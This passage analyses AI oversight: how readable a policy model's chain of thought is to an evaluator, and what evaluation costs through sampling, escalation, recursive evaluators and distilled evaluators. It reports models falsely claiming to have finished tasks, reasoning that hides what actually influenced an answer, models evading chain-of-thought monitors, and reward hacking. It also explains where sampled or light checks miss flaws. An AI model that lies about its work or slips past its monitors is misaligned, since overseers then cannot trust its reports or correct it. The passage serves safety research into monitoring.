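Reading a policy's reasoning and debating its arguments both depend on the policy putting what matters into words, but it need not write down everything. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. An evaluator that also knows this can follow the work. Sharing weights with the policy is an advantage here, because the evaluator can fill in any step that the policy skipped as obvious.

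The record fails when it leaves out something the evaluator doesn't know or can't work out, or puts it in a form the evaluator can't understand. Some misbehaviour takes so little thought that it leaves no trace. Guan and colleagues gave policies tasks they couldn't complete because the tools were broken, and some policies claimed to have finished anyway. That lie required no reasoning, and the evaluator missed many such cases.

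*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues that training shapes the chain of thought to help the policy produce a high-scoring output, so the reasoning may omit information that an evaluator needs but the policy doesn't. The paper proposes training models to keep their reasoning informative. Its method never shows the policy an evaluator's verdicts, so the policy has no particular evaluator to learn to evade. When other training had made models' reasoning less informative, the method restored much of the lost information.

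More capable models may write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from the same tests, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the evaluator. Longer reasoning was still easier to monitor, but GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because its chains of thought were shorter and more often nearly empty. Most of the gap closed when the two models reasoned at similar length, except on one medical test. In that test, mentioning the patient's own diagnosis shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical justification. An evaluator that trusted this reasoning would have missed the influence.

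Models can also sometimes hide their reasoning on purpose. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade evaluators that read the chain of thought, though mainly in tests that instructed them to. An evaluator should therefore check the record against files, logs and other evidence that the policy did not write.

A company that needs a model's record of its work may be unable to get it, even if the record is honest. When Guan and colleagues ran their tests, outside developers could see only summaries of the reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 models and Anthropic's Claude 4 models.

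A policy can't write down some kinds of knowledge for the evaluator, as in Leike's examples of the biological model and the unexplained intuition about a prime. Asking the policy more questions doesn't help, and debaters have no steps to dispute. A copy of the model may share the intuition and agree with the answer, but a person would then have two unexplained opinions from the same weights.

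## What does it cost to match or exceed the policy's compute?

An evaluator that has the policy's files, tools and record still needs compute to read and think. The developer pays for this compute on top of the policy's own run, and whatever the evaluator uses is no longer available to the policy. The amount needed depends on what "matching the policy" means.

### Ways to count a match

Suppose a policy makes 16 attempts at a task, each costing one unit of compute, and submits one of them. An evaluator that spends one unit on the submitted answer matches the policy per attempt. To match it per delivered answer, the evaluator needs 16 units, which the developer can use in several ways:

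| Use of the 16 units | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One light check of each attempt | Submitting a poor attempt when a better one exists | Flaws that a light check misses, because the policy has 16 chances to get one through |
| Sixteen light checks of the submitted answer | Oversights that vary from one reading to the next | Flaws that every quick reading misses |
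| One deep check of the submitted answer | Flaws that take many tests or a long argument to uncover | A misjudgement in that one reading |

If all 16 attempts are wrong and a light check accepts 30% of wrong answers, at least one attempt passes 99.7% of the time. A deep check of only the submitted attempt would pass it just 5% of the time if the check accepts 5% of wrong answers. Light checks of every attempt are more useful when some attempts are right and the flaws in the others are easy to see, because a deep check can reject a bad submission but can't replace it with a better one.

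In the earlier export example, the agent's record is 1.5 million tokens long, but the agent processed 30 million tokens of input over 300 steps because it reprocessed earlier text along the way. An evaluator that reads the record once processes 5% as much text. The difference in price is smaller because providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed. An evaluator could also write as much reasoning as the agent and still have seen almost nothing that the agent saw. Token counts leave out the cost of test runs, which use time on other machines.

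### What evaluation adds to the bill

Let an evaluation cost c times as much as a policy run, and let the developer evaluate a fraction f of runs. Then N runs cost N units and their evaluations cost f × N × c, so the extra cost per run is

overhead = f × c

An evaluation that costs three times as much as a run adds 60% to the bill if the developer evaluates one run in five.

In published figures, c ranges from a few hundredths to well above 1. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives prices for PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which an agent tries to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured the compute that two kinds of evaluator used to check contest mathematics.

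| Work | Evaluator | c |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a paper, by an o1 agent ($400 per paper) | o3-mini ($66) | 0.17 |
| The same | o1 itself (about $830) | 2.1 |
| Writing a paper's code without running it (about $200) | An AI judge ($10) | 0.05 |
| Solving a contest problem, by a model with 32 billion parameters | A reasoning model built from the same one, checking each solution once | 1.55 |
| The same | A model with 1.5 billion parameters that gives only a score | 0.02 |

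In both comparisons, the evaluator built from the policy's own model cost more than the work it judged. PaperBench has 8,316 grading criteria, so its judge answers an average of about 416 separate questions per attempt. The o1 prices are old, but cheaper models would not necessarily change the ratio. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. If the policy and the evaluator run on the same model, a price cut reduces both costs by the same proportion and leaves c unchanged.

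### What developers pay for review

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* puts the average price of an AI review at $15 to $25, depending on the size and complexity of the change. Several agents examine the change in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem, and a further step checks their findings against how the code behaves. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, a review by Opus 5.5 at high effort cost 12 cents, less than a hundredth as much. That experiment used one reviewer on small patches to one project, so the two prices don't show what the extra money buys.

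At $20 a review, a team that makes 100 changes a week would pay about $2,000 a week. If engineers update each change five times and the company reviews every update, it would pay $10,000. For busy repositories, Anthropic suggests a manual mode, in which someone requests reviews only for chosen changes, which lowers f. The pressure to do this grows with code output. TechRadar's *Anthropic launches a new code review tool to check AI-generated content* reports that code output per engineer at Anthropic grew 200% in a year. If the number of changes grows as fast, the same coverage costs three times as much, and a company that keeps its review budget constant has to cut f × c by two thirds.

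OpenAI chose to review everything. According to Trębacz and colleagues, its reviewer checks every proposed code change inside the company. They kept a low "safety tax" in mind, and the tax includes engineers' time as well as compute. They value a comment from the reviewer by

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking it − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct code review comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes 15 more. If 80% of comments are correct, each saves 35 minutes on average. If only 20% are correct, each loses 10 minutes on average, so an evaluator that uses little compute can still waste more time than it saves. For this reason, Trębacz and colleagues accepted a reviewer that finds somewhat fewer bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, arguing that people will bypass a slow or noisy one.

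Developers also pay to test the policy as a whole, a cost that recurs with each version of the system rather than each run. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks, and Hugging Face estimates that repeating each test eight times to measure reliability would cost $320,000. Researchers can cut question-and-answer benchmarks to a hundredth of their size and still rank models in nearly the same order, but they can cut agent benchmarks only by a factor of 2 to 3.5, because each item is a long run that varies between attempts. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that larger tests of models' security skills were becoming too expensive to build, and that some testers had days instead of weeks to examine a model before release.

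### Christiano and Dai on a costly overseer

Reinforcement learning can require a verdict on every attempt the policy makes in training, so a high c matters even more there. In an online discussion of Christiano's proposals, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how a developer could stay competitive while using an overseer that costs much more than other people's reward functions. Christiano replied that the cost is acceptable if the overseer gives few enough verdicts. If it is ten times as expensive as the policy, it has to judge fewer than one run in ten. In the formula, c is 10 and f is below 0.1, so oversight costs less than the runs themselves.

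The policy would learn from the remaining runs by semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent makes many attempts but receives rewards for only some. Christiano hoped developers could supply rough, easily computed measures of success as hints, while the compute-intensive verdicts defined the actual goal. He also thought even a tenfold slowdown might be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning.

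Dai questioned whether such an agent could perform as well as one trained in the ordinary way. An agent that learns from a simple reward can model that reward accurately and use the rest of its capacity to search for actions that score well. If the overseer uses ten times as much compute as the agent, the agent may need much of its capacity just to approximate the overseer's judgement. It would then consider fewer actions and choose among them with cruder rules. Another reader doubted that a few verdicts contain enough information to determine what the overseer wants.

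Neither side had measurements, and the answer depends on how much a policy learns from each label. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris raises the possibility that large models need fewer labels. If they do, it may be best to train them on far fewer and far more expensive labels than developers use today, which would favour Christiano's arrangement. A reader of the post pointed to a study in which larger reinforcement learning models learned more from each sample, though the study trained several agents together.

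### A budget for each action

Shlegeris thinks the more central case for scalable oversight is an AI system that takes too many actions for people to examine each one thoroughly, even though they could assess any single action given enough time. Much writing on the subject instead imagines a system whose actions no person could ever understand. Because the developer can't examine every action thoroughly, it has to set a per-action oversight budget, and the size of that budget determines how subtle a problem the oversight can detect. For the first very powerful systems, which may not be much smarter than people, Shlegeris finds it implausible that a dangerous action would go unnoticed if a company spent its whole project budget examining it, but very plausible that the action would go unnoticed under the budget the company can actually give it.

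Suppose the export agent's run costs $30 and the company allows 20% more for oversight. Spread over 300 actions, the extra $6 comes to 2 cents each, which is enough for a brief check. The company could instead spend 40 cents on each of the 15 actions that look riskiest and nothing on the other 285.

Shlegeris separates two ways oversight of a given quality can fall short: throughput is too low if the developer can't afford enough verdicts, and latency is too high if the verdicts arrive too late to use. More money helps with throughput, because a developer can run a thousand reviews at once, but it doesn't make any single review finish sooner.

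Latency matters most when the agent has to wait for approval. According to Anthropic, an AI review of a code change takes 20 minutes on average. One such review at the end of a five-hour run would add 7% to its length, but waiting that long before each of the agent's 300 actions would add 100 hours. Shlegeris adds that online training, in which a model learns as it works, is less effective when labels arrive late. A developer can avoid some of the delay by letting the agent continue and undoing any work that fails review, but only if the work can be undone.

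### When evaluators need evaluating

An evaluator makes mistakes, so a developer may want a second evaluator to judge its verdicts, and a third to judge the second. Let r = f × c, and suppose the ratio is the same at every level. The first level of evaluation costs r, the second costs r times as much as that, or r², and so on:

total cost = 1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r), if r is below 1

| r | Example | Total cost, with the policy's run as 1 |
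|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | Every run, with an evaluator at about a sixth of the cost | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | One run in 20, with an evaluator at ten times the cost | 2 |
| 0.9 | Nine runs in ten, with an evaluator at the same cost | 10 |
| 1 or more | Every run, with an evaluator at the same cost | No limit |

Under Christiano's rule, an overseer that costs ten times as much as a run must judge fewer than one run in ten, which is the same condition that r is below 1. Full matching at every level doesn't meet this condition, because each level adds the cost of another run. With ten levels of evaluators, the total is 11 times the cost of the run alone. If o1 judged its own PaperBench work, then those judgements, then the second set of judgements, the ratio of 2.1 would bring the total to almost 17 times the cost of the original work. A developer who wants many levels has to judge only a sample, use evaluators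 that cost less than what they judge, or both.

The ratio of each level's cost to that of the level before can fall as the levels go up. Recursive reward modeling already requires each level's task to be easier than the one before. If the ratio starts at 1 and halves at each level, the total cost levels off at about 2.6 times the cost of the policy's own work. The developer can then match the policy's compute once, when judging the policy's own work, and use less at each later level.

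A developer can also stop the chain by testing an evaluator once instead of judging its every verdict. To show with 95% confidence that its false acceptance rate is below 0.5%, the evaluator has to reject all of about 600 wrong answers. At $20 a review, that costs $12,000, plus the cost of establishing that the answers are wrong. Spread over 10,000 reviews, the $12,000 adds $1.20 to each. The developer has to repeat the test when the policy changes enough to make new kinds of mistake.

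### More attempts or more checks?

A developer with a fixed budget has an alternative to evaluation, which is to spend everything on the policy. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared two ways of using the same compute on mathematics and science questions. A model could write many solutions and submit the most common final answer, or it could write fewer and check each one several times before choosing the best. In both cases the solver and the checker were the same model or, for the smaller models, the checker was a fine-tuned version of the solver. The cost is

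C = S × (1 + λV)

where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks per solution and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. In the earlier formula, c is λV. The fine-tuned checkers wrote up to twice as much as the solver, so λ was 2. With 32 checks each, four solutions cost as much as 260 unchecked ones.

Earlier studies had given both methods the same number of solutions, and by that measure checking looked efficient, since it equalled the majority vote with a quarter as many. Once the checks counted towards the budget, the result reversed:

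| Solver and test | Compute needed to equal the majority vote's best | Compute needed for a better result | Gain over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school competition problems | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, the same | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B (a reasoning model), AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | 256 times | Nearly double |

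AIME problems are much harder than the school problems, which explains why checking gained most in the last row. On a hard question the right answer may be rare among the solutions, so a vote won't find it but a good checker can. Training the checker also helped. After fine-tuning as a checker, Llama 3.1 8B needed as little as a sixteenth of the compute for the same result. Singhi and colleagues fitted the best split at each compute budget and found that a tenfold larger budget should go into about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

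Evaluation is a better use of compute when the scoring model is small. On AIME 2025, a single solution from Montgomery and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter solver was right 52% of the time. Taking a vote among 32 solutions raised accuracy to 66.6%, while picking the solution that the 1.5-billion-parameter evaluator scored highest raised it to only 60.8%. Combining the votes with the scores raised it to 69.1% and added 2% to the compute. The reasoning checker, which uses much more compute, beat this combination only at budgets large enough for about 35 solutions, where more solutions helped little.

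Such comparisons depend on which compute is counted. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) used an evaluator to steer each solution as the policy wrote it, which raised accuracy and reduced the number of tokens the policy wrote. But in their main experiments the policy had 1.5 billion parameters and the evaluator had 7 billion, so counting only the policy's tokens leaves out a large part of the compute.

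For a company that wants the most right answers per dollar, these results favour spending on the policy until the budget is large. They are much less useful for deciding whether to trust the policy. A majority vote works only when answers are short enough to compare, such as numbers, and two 140-line code changes almost never match. The vote also requires the policy's mistakes to differ between attempts. If the policy makes the same mistake in most attempts, or inserts the same hidden flaw in each, the vote selects it, so extra attempts give no protection.

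### Checking a sample or escalating the doubtful cases

Sampling lowers f. Opus 5.5 at high effort rejected 55% of the wrong patches in Shen and colleagues' experiment. If it reviewed a random tenth of all changes, it would stop any given wrong change 5.5% of the time, but it would catch at least one of 50 wrong changes 94% of the time. Sampling can therefore reveal a recurring fault in a policy, but it offers almost no protection against a single very harmful action. For training, Christiano suggested oversampling high-stakes decisions and scaling down their rewards to compensate, which requires knowing in advance which decisions are high-stakes. Dai's doubt about sampling concerns competition, since a rival that gives its policy a verdict on every run may train a better one.

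Escalation keeps a light check on everything and reserves the deep check for doubtful cases. If the light check costs 2% of a run and sends a tenth of runs to a deep check that costs as much as a run, the overhead is 12%. *BudgetVerify* (2026), which deals with answers to financial questions, trains a router to make this choice:

1. Run several levels of verification on a set of past answers, recording which verdicts were right and what each level cost.
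2. Label each answer with the level that gave the best result for its cost.
3. Train a model to predict that label for new answers.

Distributing checks unevenly can also improve results. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) tested this on the intermediate steps of mathematics solutions. Checking every step took 64 verifier calls and gave 45.0% accuracy, while a selective method took 54 calls and gave 51.8%.

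Escalation can only catch flawed work that the light check flags. If the light check flags 60% of flawed work and the deep check rejects 90% of the flawed work it receives, together they stop 54%, and improving the deep check can't raise that above 60%.

Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, show what a trigger may be detecting. They had a model with 4 billion parameters answer mathematics problems, then sent some answers back to the same model to test and, if necessary, correct:

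| What the model did | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Right answers turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, up to 4,096 tokens | 59.0% | 4,313 | None |
| The same, then a second look at every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 | 2.2% |
| The same, then a second look at 48% of answers | 76.3% | 7,104 | 1.0% |
| One attempt, up to 8,192 tokens | 76.0% | 5,124 | None |

Selective checking did slightly better than checking everything, and it turned fewer right answers into wrong ones. But a longer first attempt did as well as either and used 28% fewer tokens than selective checking, which is an argument against escalation. Many of the short attempts had failed because they ran out of tokens. A simple trigger using signs such as whether the attempt had finished did nearly as well as a trained language model, with 75.9% accuracy. Such a trigger will find unfinished work but is unlikely to find a polished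 answer with a hidden flaw, which is what an evaluator most needs to examine. Dip and colleagues recommend choosing a good budget for the first attempt before adding checks, and keeping checks for uses where a record of them or protection against harmful changes matters.

### Weaver and other small evaluators

A developer can reduce c by training a small model to imitate an expensive evaluator, a technique called distillation. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, did this with a system called Weaver, which first combines many imperfect evaluators into a strong one:

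1. A model writes 100 responses to each question, and 33 reward models and AI judges score each response.
2. Weaver turns the scores into yes-or-no votes and discards the least informative evaluators.
3. It estimates how reliable each remaining evaluator is from how often the evaluators agree with one another. It needs known answers for only 1% of the questions, to estimate how often responses are right.
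4. It combines the votes, giving reliable evaluators more weight, and submits the response most likely to be right.

Across four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, the first response was right 68.4% of the time on average, and the majority vote 72.2%. Weaver's choice was right 87.7% of the time, close to the 91.9% that a perfect judge could have reached with the same responses. Running the evaluators used far more compute than taking a vote, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's ratings. The small model kept about 98% of Weaver's performance and used 97.3% less compute. The paper's abstract puts the saving in verification compute at 99.97%, but the paper reports that judging 100 responses took 35.35 exaFLOPs for Weaver and 1.01 for the small model (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ calculations), which is also a saving of about 97%.

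Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to supervision. Weaver's estimates assume that evaluators' errors are independent given whether the response is correct, but the researchers found that extra evaluators helped less and less because they made similar errors on hard questions. They also trained the small model on 80% of a set of questions and tested it on the rest, so it judged the same kind of work by the same kind of solver in both. A policy that searches for answers the small model scores highly would present it with unfamiliar ones. Giving the small model more compute may not help then, since Venkatkrishna and colleagues found that small evaluators gain least from longer thinking.

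A compromise is to let a weak evaluator discard bad candidates and a stronger one rank the rest. Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2025) found in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* that this was 11.65 times faster than running every program through the full set of tests, but 8.33% less accurate. The competitive objection to small evaluators is that they lose accuracy on every task and that developers must build a new one whenever the policy moves to a different kind of work.

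### Giving the policy less

Instead of raising the evaluator's budget, a developer can limit the policy's to what the evaluator can check. Suppose the total budget for a task is fixed. If evaluation costs f × c for each unit that the policy uses, the policy receives a share of

1 / (1 + f × c)

With an evaluator that matches it on every run, the policy gets half. Forethought's rule of thumb, by which ten times as much inference is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training, gives a rough idea of the loss:

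| Overhead (f × c) | Policy's share of the budget | Equivalent reduction in pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 1.07 times |
| 1 | 50% | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 9% | 5.4 times |

A rival that skips evaluation keeps this advantage, which is the competitive argument against a cap. The strength of that argument depends on the task. In AISI's tests, going from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, so a company could give half of the larger budget to an evaluator with almost no loss in score. No model finished the hacking exercise The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so a company that halved a budget of 40 million would have lost the ability to finish it.

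The evaluator's share of compute may also have to grow. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that a fixed evaluation covers less of the work as agents become more capable, because longer runs and more intricate reasoning take more information to judge. The paper assumes this in a mathematical model and does not measure it. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation has called for studies measuring how much compute graders need, relative to the agents they grade, to keep reward hacking low.

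If the price of a given capability falls far enough in a year, a cautious developer can do last year's work with full evaluation for less than it paid to do that work without evaluation. Its rivals can spend the same savings on longer runs on harder tasks, so the cap puts the developer at the least disadvantage in work where last year's capability is good enough.
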